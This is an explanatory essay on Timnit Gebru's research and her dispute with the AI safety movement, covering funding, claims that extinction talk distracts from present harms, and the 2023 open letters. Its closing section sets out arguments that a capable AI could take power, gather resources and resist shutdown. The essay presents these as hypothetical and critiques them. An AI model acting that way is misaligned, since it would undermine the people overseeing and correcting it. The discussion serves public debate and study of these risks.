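# Timnit Gebru and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

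## Gebru's path to AI ethics, up to 2021

Timnit Gebru is an Ethiopian-born computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. She co-wrote two of the most discussed papers in that field and co-led Google's ethical AI research team until the company ended her employment in December 2020. A year later, she founded her own research institute. She has since become a leading critic of people who fear that advanced AI systems could escape human control. The dispute is about which dangers deserve money, attention and laws. Gebru and her allies argue that talk of future catastrophe draws all three away from people whom AI already hurts, and that it suits the companies building the technology. Their opponents reply that the future danger is real and neglected, and that a society can deal with both present and future dangers.

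People usually call the two sides AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics means research and advocacy on harms that AI systems and their makers cause people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. A typical problem is a hiring program that ranks applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from another. AI safety means research and advocacy on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, above all loss of human control. A safety researcher might ask how to tell whether an AI agent that behaves well in tests will also do so when nobody is checking.

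Much of the dispute concerns the part of AI safety that developed alongside effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing the most good and is a large funder of AI safety. Many in the movement hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists pay special attention to existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, because a very large number of future lives may depend on avoiding them. In AI, the worry centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has differing definitions but broadly means a hypothetical or emerging system that can do most intellectual work people can do.

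### Early work and early doubts

Gebru studied electrical engineering at Stanford, designed audio circuits at Apple, and in 2013 joined the Stanford laboratory of Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet database of labelled pictures had helped start the boom in machine learning. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes her doctoral project. She and her collaborators trained software to recognise makes of car, ran it on Google Street View pictures of 200 American cities, and found 22 million cars. They could use the cars to estimate characteristics of the people who lived nearby. Areas with more pickup trucks tended to have more white residents, and areas with more vans tended to have more crime.

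In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Its reporters found that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, though the program's maker disputed their analysis. Gebru began to wonder whether the crime figures in her own project reflected biased policing. In the last chapter of her thesis, she wrote that most work based on data mining, including her own, suffered from algorithmic bias.

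By then she had already encountered the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and found it odd. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast interview from November 2026 (Duran, 2026), she said that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he feared AI as an existential risk, and whether climate change was not the real one. By her account, Musk answered that climate change would not kill every single human, whereas AI could. She was recalling this eleven years later, but it fits what she wrote at the time. TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) quotes an article that she drafted after a conference in 2015 and never published. In it, she wrote that she was very concerned about the future of AI, not because of "rogue machines taking over" but because of the homogeneous group of men developing it.

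Musk's reported answer depends on how "existential" is defined. If a danger is existential only if it could kill everybody, climate change may not qualify, however many people it kills. Gebru was asking about damage already under way and who suffers it. Neither was wrong on the facts, so more evidence would not have settled the exchange.

Gebru's first cause was the make-up of the field. At the main machine-learning conference in 2016, she counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees. She and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe turned an email list into Black in AI, an organisation for Black researchers, which held its first workshop in December 2017. Two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Samy Bengio, attended the workshop and suggested that she join them.

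### "Gender Shades"

Gebru had meanwhile begun advising Joy Buolamwini, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had noticed that some face-detection software worked less well on Black people. Together they tested three products, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

Buolamwini and Gebru had to build their own test before they could evaluate the products. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of faces and 86.2% of another, so a product could score well on either while failing on almost everyone with darker skin. For the new test, they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament and with populations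 near either end of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types. The researchers called the first three types lighter and the rest darker, and counted how often each product got the gender wrong.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
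| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The products had respectable overall accuracy, from 87.9% to 93.7%, but darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and more than 60% of each product's errors.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the gaps arose because the European portraits were better photographs. They looked at South Africa alone, where the picture quality was consistent and the range of skin types wide, and the pattern held. Microsoft's product misjudged the gender of 23.8% of the darker women and of nobody in the other three groups. They did not claim to know the cause. Skin colour might correlate with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. The study tested how well software guesses gender, though press reports often describe it as a test of facial recognition, which matches a face to a name. Buolamwini and Gebru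 left it to later work to find out whether facial recognition has the same gaps.

The study helps to explain what Gebru would later accept as evidence of harm. It concerned products already on sale and identifiable people, and it gave the makers a number they could check and reduce. IBM and Microsoft issued contrite statements and, according to TIME, updated their data. Nobody can measure the risk of human extinction this way, because there are no past cases to sample and no victims yet. People in AI safety take that as a reason to think carefully in advance, while Gebru sees it as allowing powerful people to name whatever danger suits them.

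Her next project, at Microsoft, drew on her years as a hardware engineer. Makers of electronic parts supply a data sheet for each component, and Gebru and her collaborators proposed the same for the datasets used in AI systems. "Datasheets for Datasets" asked engineers to record what a dataset contained, so that its gaps would not come as a surprise.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

In September 2018 Gebru moved to Google, where she led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Two years later the industry was excited about large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in June 2020, could write fluent sonnets, jokes and computer code. Gebru wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not,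 and they decided to write a paper together, with one of Bender's students and members of Gebru's team.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed existing research, without reporting new experiments, and asked whether ever larger models were worth it.

Bender and colleagues began with cost and energy use. An earlier study by Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure was unusually high because the procedure included an automated search for the best network design. Training BERT, a Google model, without such a search took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues were more troubled by who bears the harm. They noted that the Maldives may be under water by 2100, and that nobody was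 building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of web text is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filtering can make the sample less representative. One large collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 listed words, mostly to do with sex, and so lost text from communities of gay and transgender people. When developers gather more text than anyone can describe, they incur what Bender and colleagues called "documentation debt". They recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

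Models trained on such text absorb its prejudices. Bender and colleagues cited findings that BERT associated mentions of disability with more negative words, and that GPT-3 could produce abusive text in response to harmless prompts. Audits are of limited help because the auditor must know beforehand which groups to check.

The paper takes its name from an argument about meaning. Human language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A language model is trained only on the forms, and learns which tend to follow which. On this view it strings words together "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they do with any text, and so trust text that no one vouches for. Israeli police, for example, once arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning"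 as "attack them". Bender and colleagues also thought that the race for bigger models was misdirecting research, since models that beat tests of language understanding by manipulating form would bring nobody closer to a machine that understands.

Some of this was forecast, and five years later the forecasts have a mixed record. Bender and colleagues expected models to keep growing as long as size brought better results, and the models did. They warned that running a model might eventually cost far more than training it, a concern that has grown as chatbots have become widely used. Bender told Tech Brew (2023) that she had somewhat anticipated the companies' plans, but not how widely they would use the models in search engines. She and her colleagues also foresaw that later models would train on text written by earlier ones, which developers now do both deliberately and by accident. They were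 less accurate in guessing that even large companies could not retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. The leading developers now release new models several times a year.

Later results have challenged the paper's claim about understanding more than its other claims. Bender and colleagues wrote that language models succeed only in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form. Models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A defender can fairly reply that mathematics is the purest manipulation of form, and that today's systems fall outside the paper's definition of a language model because they also learn from feedback on whether their answers are right. But these replies leave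 the parrot argument of little help in predicting what such systems will be able to do, which is where many readers had found it reassuring. The paper's warnings about undocumented data, bias and unaccountable text do not depend on that argument, and they still stand. The other side of the dispute also cited the paper, in the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development.

### The departure from Google

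The paper set off the events that ended Gebru's job at Google. On 19 November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, gave her until the 27th to withdraw it or take the Google employees' names off it. How to characterize what happened is still disputed. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed an email from each side.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, gave the company's account. He said the team had shared the paper one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then found it below standard because it left out newer work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru responded that she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, which included naming everyone the managers had consulted. Dean wrote that Google accepted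 "her decision to resign".

Gebru says she told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Her manager could only read her the objections aloud from a confidential document, and she was not allowed to know who had written it. She replied with six pages of questions and was asked to confirm the withdrawal. She then offered to remove her own name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she would leave once her team was stable. She also wrote to an internal list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they had no effect. The next day, 2 December, Kacholia ended her employment immediately, citing that email as conduct unfit for a manager. Gebru says Google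 fired her.

The two accounts mostly agree on the sequence of events. Gebru named terms for staying, and Google refused them and chose an earlier date than she had proposed. That can be called a resignation, but an employer who merely accepts one does not usually also complain about the employee's conduct and cut off her email while she is on holiday. Dean's case against the quality of the paper looks weak. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) noted that the draft had 128 references and did mention research on smaller models and on measuring bias. The conference accepted the paper. It may not have been the whole reason for her departure. Simonite could not establish who had decided to block it, and spoke to a Google researcher who called Gebru's behaviour "very far outside the norm" and said that some colleagues avoided certain subjects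 for fear of an argument with her. Others told him that resistance grew whenever research came close to search and advertising, where Google makes its money. Dean later said he was sorry that the company had not handled the matter more sensitively. By then Google had also fired Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential documents. She had been searching her email for records of discrimination.

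### What she took from it, and DAIR

Gebru did not conclude that companies should stop doing ethics research. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020) two weeks after she left, she asked for legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside oversight. Without these, she said, in-house researchers risked serving as a "fig leaf". She did not think universities were much purer, since the same people move between the two and the same companies pay for the conferences. Her main point was that researchers needed more choices of funding than corporations or DARPA, the American military's research agency.

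Gebru told Quartz that she had long thought of starting an institute, but would have done it slowly if she had not lost her job the way she did. On 2 December 2021, a year to the day after leaving Google, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from foundations. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she said that AI "needs to be brought back down to earth" and that people had raised it to a superhuman level that made it seem inevitable and beyond control.

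The institute's early projects show what she meant. Raesetje Sefala, a researcher from a township in South Africa's Limpopo province, used computer vision to trace how apartheid shaped the country's geography. Meron Estifanos, an advocate for refugees with no technical training, joined as a paid fellow so that she would be credited by name on research that drew on her knowledge. Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022) reports a talk in which she contrasted this approach with the field's drive to build single models for every purpose. "I'm totally against that," she said. "We have to work context by context, community by community."

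## The dispute over money and attention, from 2021

Gebru's quarrel with the AI safety movement became public while she was preparing to launch DAIR. In November 2021 she attacked longtermism in a Twitter thread, and she returned to it repeatedly over the following months. One of her threads quoted an essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, who accused longtermists of ignoring present injustice and undervaluing people in poor countries. *How to engage with AI 4 social justice actors*, a post by a sympathetic effective altruist, quotes her as saying that the movement's members in Silicon Valley were "convincing themselves" that the harm they did was the best thing they could be doing.

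Effective altruists disagreed about how to answer Gebru. One replied that of course the movement should work on present harms from technology too. Another thought this conceded too much, arguing that critics overstated those harms and that money would do more good against global poverty, factory farming or existential risk. The second reply confirms part of her complaint, since it shows that some effective altruists had compared the harms she worked on with other causes and ranked them low.

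The journalist Kelsey Piper brought the quarrel to a wider audience in August 2022 with *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022). The article contrasted work on biased and intrusive systems with work on alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to do what people want. Piper wrote that ethics researchers thought the alignment camp was obsessed with problems that might never arise, while many alignment researchers thought ethics work at the big labs was "glorified public relations". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, admitted that some people working on long-term policy ignored or played down immediate harms. Gebru partly agreed with the alignment camp about the labs, and had warned in 2020 that in-house ethics teams could become a fig leaf.

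### The "Wired" essay

On 11 November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. On 30 November, while journalists were asking what else he had funded, Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* that the movement was driving the research agenda in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems".

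Gebru argued that billionaires linked to effective altruism had paid for AI labs, research institutes and campus courses. She cited $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, $704 million raised by Anthropic and $100,000 in prizes at a research workshop. She said that researchers' priorities follow the funding, that the resulting quest for "beneficial AGI" set off a race to build ever more powerful systems, and that this race harms marginalised people.

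The $1 billion was a pledge by Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon, Infosys and several others, made when they announced OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. According to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy*, tax filings show that $133.2 million had arrived by 2021, about 13% of the pledge. Musk's share is uncertain. He claimed to have given $100 million and later said it was more like $50 million. The Tribune's *Musk never donated 100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* reports that journalists at TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him in the filings. But filings can miss money given indirectly, and Musk's foundation gave $10 million to another nonprofit while OpenAI was waiting for its tax status.

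It is also doubtful how much of this money came from effective altruists. Musk has said that a book on longtermism by William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, closely matches his philosophy, and Thiel spoke at an early gathering of effective altruists. But neither follows the movement's defining practice of comparing causes and funding those where a dollar does the most good. Amazon and Infosys are not part of the movement. The clearest contribution came from its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, equal to more than a fifth of what the nonprofit had received by 2021. Gebru could have made her point better with that grant than with Musk and Thiel.

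Her claim about Anthropic was better supported. The company announced investments of $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, which add up to the $704 million she cited. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, led the first round. Bankman-Fried led the second, and his companies put in about $500 million. The investors received shares in return, so this money does not belong in a total of charitable grants. But people with close ties to effective altruism did pay most of the early costs of a company that now builds some of the world's most capable models.

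The $100,000 was prize money that the organisers of an AI safety workshop advertised. It is far smaller than the other two figures, but a student choosing a topic may care more about a prize than about a company's share sale.

That is roughly how the second step works, and it is plausible for a small field. A funder that pays for doctoral places, institutes and student courses can create a research community. By 2023 the Washington Post was asking how universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Gebru's claim about the research agenda of AI as a whole is harder to defend, because companies pay for most of the expensive work. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, more than seven times the total donations the nonprofit received up to 2021.

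The third step, that the money led to the race, is the weakest if it is about money alone. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI says its founders already worried in 2017 that AGI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise in donations. OpenAI wrote this for a legal fight with Musk, so it is hardly neutral, but the founders' later conduct supports it, since they set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and turned to investors. By then Google had owned DeepMind, a lab with the same goal, for five years. Google, Microsoft and Meta also had commercial reasons to build large models, whether or not philanthropists cared about extinction. The race would probably have happened without effective altruism's money, though perhaps later and without Anthropic in its present form.

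Gebru has a better case if the third step is about ideas. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to leaving AGI to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind to find funding. Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety, had spent years warning that AGI could kill everyone. Many in AI safety now regret that people who feared the technology helped to start companies that build it.

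There is good evidence of the harm described in the last step. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. But the companies that hire such workers are responsible first. How much blame effective altruists deserve depends on how much of the race they caused, which is the subject of the third step.

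Effective altruists who replied to Gebru often accepted her account of the present harms but rejected the link to themselves. One wrote that they would not miss large language models if developers withdrew them from public use and kept them as experiments, and thought the best answer to Gebru was to work on the problems she raised. Others, replying to her earlier threads, complained of guilt by association and said that the case for AI safety does not depend on longtermism, because a catastrophe would kill people alive today.

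These replies have some merit. A field's funding can explain its size and give reason to check its conclusions, but it cannot show that the danger the field studies is imaginary. But the replies do not fully answer the funding complaint. A few donors did gain great influence over which AI dangers researchers studied, and the collapse of FTX showed how little anyone had checked one of those donors.

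### How much each side receives

The sums on the two sides are hard to compare because some are promises, others are grants spread over several years, and the largest are the value of shares.

| Money | Date | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to OpenAI | 2015 | $1 billion | Promises by several people and companies |
| Donations to OpenAI's nonprofit | To 2021 | $133.2 million | Money received |
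| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | One grant over three years |
| Open Philanthropy to a Georgetown University centre on technology and security | 2019 | $55 million | One grant over five years |
| Anthropic's first two rounds | 2021–22 | $704 million | Investment in return for shares |
| DAIR's launch | 2021 | $3.7 million | Grants from several foundations |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR | August 2023 | $1.1 million | One grant over two years |
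| Ten American foundations | November 2023 | Over $200 million | A pledge with no timetable |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | October 2025 | $500 million | A pledge over five years |

Open Philanthropy's single grant to OpenAI was about eight times DAIR's starting funds. That supports Gebru's picture of the field when she wrote. The grant to Georgetown supports it less well, because the centre studies national security and economic competition as well as catastrophic risk.

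Work on AI's present harms has since gained rich backers. The foundations behind the 2023 and 2025 pledges want AI to serve the public interest, and their aims include protecting democracy, workers and education. The pledges are large, but they cover far more than the kind of research Gebru does, and promised money may not arrive, as the OpenAI pledge showed.

Both sides are small compared with the AI companies. OpenAI's nonprofit reported revenue of $691,000 and total assets of $14.7 million for 2024, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. After the company reorganised in 2025, the same nonprofit held shares worth roughly $130 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* points out that much of this wealth is on paper, that the foundation has no required minimum annual payout, and that it shares all but one of its board members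 with the company. If the foundation spends even a small part of that sum on AI's effects, it could outspend everyone else in this dispute.

### The distraction claim

Gebru's other complaint is about attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) names her among the prominent critics who argue that talk of existential risk distracts people from pressing current problems. The complaint grew much louder in 2023, after two open letters brought wide publicity to the risk of losing control of AI. That June, the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *AI and the falling sky* adds that technology leaders have conflicts of interest when they lead the public debate on ethics.

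Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on "Gender Shades", said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and lawmakers' attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* explained such a shift by saying that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

The claim has had supporters whom Gebru would not welcome. Swoboda and colleagues also list Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer challenges. Dismissing talk of doomsday evidently suited Meta, although critics often say that such talk benefits technology companies.

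Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, explained when the claim would hold in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). If AI safety and AI ethics share a fixed pool of attention, ethics loses whatever safety gains. But publicity about safety might also make people care more about the effects of AI in general, which would enlarge the pool and bring some of the added attention to ethics. For example, if safety gains ten units of attention, ethics loses ten if the pool stays the same size but gains five if the pool grows by fifteen. Only evidence can show which case is closer to the truth.

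Häggström had expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never objected to ethicists' work, only to their insistence that talk of AI safety should stop. He did not count statements systematically, and he noted exceptions, including snide remarks by Yudkowsky. One reason for the imbalance is that the safety camp was better funded in 2022 and had little need to ask ethicists to make room.

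Häggström cites the first serious attempt to check the claim, which Erich Grunewald made in December 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp. To see what happened to AI ethics after the surge of publicity about extinction that spring, he looked at laws and policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and drew a comparison with environmentalism.

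The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, and Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit, a few days after the order, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought that an international meeting had reason to focus on global dangers.

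Grunewald used search data from January 2022 onwards and a statistical model that tried to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. Most effects were too small to tell apart from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, interest in Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and interest in copyright fell by the same amount. For Gebru herself, the estimate was a rise of 0.2, with a margin of error that included zero. The model works only if nothing it leaves out affects both kinds of interest, which Grunewald admitted was unlikely. His evidence on grants, including new money for DAIR, was limited because foundations often take months to decide, so awards made in August 2023 may reflect their priorities before the publicity.

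At about the same time, Daniel Friedrich ran a small experiment on students as a project for a course on AI governance, described in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals* (Friedrich, 2023). According to his summary, *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, 82 people answered questions about AI safety and AI bias, and he varied which subject came first. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other (a correlation of 0.28). The only significant effect was that those who thought about safety first then gave more support to policies against bias. Since he measured three attitudes in each direction, one positive result could easily be luck, and 82 students are too few to rule out that thinking about one subject modestly distracts from the other.

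The best experiment so far, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), is much larger. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third studies were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

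Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study they raised belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. The result closest to supporting Gebru came from the second study, where readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of that study, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

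*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the safety side, takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The evidence does refute the idea that frightening headlines make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. In a study of campaign messages, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly found that public concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they are about extinction.

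But Gebru and Buolamwini were mainly worried about people who control money and laws. A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million cannot give all of it to both, and a parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings. A survey taken minutes after people read five headlines also cannot show how years of publicity affect students choosing a career. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Settling that would require following the same funders and legislatures over several years to see what they dropped when they took up existential risk.

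If lawmakers' attention is scarce, company lobbyists took more of it than either camp. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* cites an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations.

The two sides can want incompatible laws even when they aren't competing for attention. A commenter on Friedrich's summary pointed out that some safety advocates had wanted only a few AI developers, to slow the race, although this would concentrate the power that ethics researchers want to disperse. The commenter also argued that a government convinced of the danger of extinction might restrict civil liberties in ways that would be unacceptable if the risk were low. Friedrich replied that other laws, such as the European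 Union's rules on digital markets, could limit the concentration of power.

Grunewald ended by doubting that the distraction argument was worth having. He thought the two sides should argue about the size of the risks instead. If the risk of extinction is negligible, any money or time spent on it is wasted, even if AI ethics loses nothing, but a substantial risk deserves a large share of both, even if other work gets less.

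## The dispute over speculative risk, from 2023

The two sides had already been arguing in public about the size of the risk for nine months when Grunewald suggested that they do so. The argument began in March 2023. OpenAI had just released its GPT-4 model, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, published an open letter responding to the race among AI labs.

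### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. Musk, Häggström, and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell all signed it.

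The letter opened by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity, and the first work it cited in support was "Stochastic Parrots". "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" Gebru responded, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that a citation only meant "they're endorsing that sentence". Even by that standard it was a poor choice. "Stochastic Parrots" did argue that language models could harm society, but one of its main reasons was that people wrongly credit the models with understanding.

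Gebru, Bender and the paper's two other named authors published a reply on 31 March. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations" and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the harms they named: exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever the labs build. They wrote that the race to larger models was a set of decisions driven by profit, and that people could choose more than its speed.

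The two sides' demands overlapped more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the four authors as agreeing with several of the recommendations, including watermarks, which they said they had proposed in 2021. Audits and liability are ways to make companies accountable. The institute said it recognised discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers as real effects of AI. But its letter asked for nothing on behalf of the people the other side listed first, those who label training data and those whose writing and pictures the companies had taken.

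Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also objected on practical grounds that nobody had said how to tell whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", and that labs could not verify a pause without a measure. No major lab paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

### Hinton's answer

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the next public warning, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no demands, so rival executives could agree to it more easily than to a rule that would bind them. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, among them the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

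Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, signed this statement. He had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers. He supported more work on them but thought a pause "utterly unrealistic", as Fortune (2023) reported. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that when CNN asked him about Gebru, he said her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. When asked about this later, he stood by it and said that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, even though these were happening now and needed urgent attention.

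The remark angered people who had been raising those concerns for years. Mitchell was upset that Hinton had not spoken up while he held a senior position at Google, especially after Gebru lost her job. Hinton said he had never dealt with Gebru there, and that colleagues he trusted disagreed about her departure. In Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, a group of digital-rights advocates criticized the public debate for ignoring alarms from "anyone who is not a masculine tech executive".

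Hinton was ranking dangers by how bad they would be. Everyone in this dispute agrees that human extinction would be a greater loss than a biased hiring program. Gebru disagrees about whether extinction by AI is likely enough to plan for, and Hinton's answer did not address that.

### Is the danger only speculation?

Gebru makes several independent objections to the idea of existential risk from AI. The simplest is that there is no evidence for it. She told Duran in November 2026 that when she tells reporters "magical machine gods don't exist", they ask how she knows. She thinks the burden of proof lies with the people who predict such machines.

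Part of Gebru's distrust goes back to an argument she heard more than ten years earlier from someone who had attended an effective altruism conference. She recalls it in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public conversation with Émile Torres. This person said that even a minuscule chance of a superintelligent machine wiping out humanity mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. She was right to be suspicious, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives could justify spending all the money on almost any far-fetched danger.

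Most people in AI safety make a different case, which does not need the probability to be tiny or the future to be vast. Häggström sets it out in three premises:

1. It is possible to build a machine far better than humans at the kinds of thinking that would help it to take power. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, and it would be odd if that search had reached the upper limit.
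2. People could build such a machine fairly soon.
3. Unless its developers take great care, the machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare.

The third premise rests on two ideas. The "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very intelligent machine would not automatically come to care about people. "Instrumental convergence" is that some intermediate steps help with nearly every goal. A machine can better achieve whatever goal it has if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it would have a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown even if nobody had programmed it to do either.

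Some premises are more secure than others. It is hard to deny that machines could outthink people unless one believes that intelligence must be biological. The timing is a forecast, and AI forecasts have been both too early and too late. The premise about goals is the most open to doubt. Orthogonality shows that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but not that companies' training methods will produce one. Instrumental convergence applies best to a machine that pursues one goal consistently for a long time, and systems trained on human writing may not behave that way. Häggström thinks it would be foolish to ignore the arguments, though he does not claim that they amount to proof.

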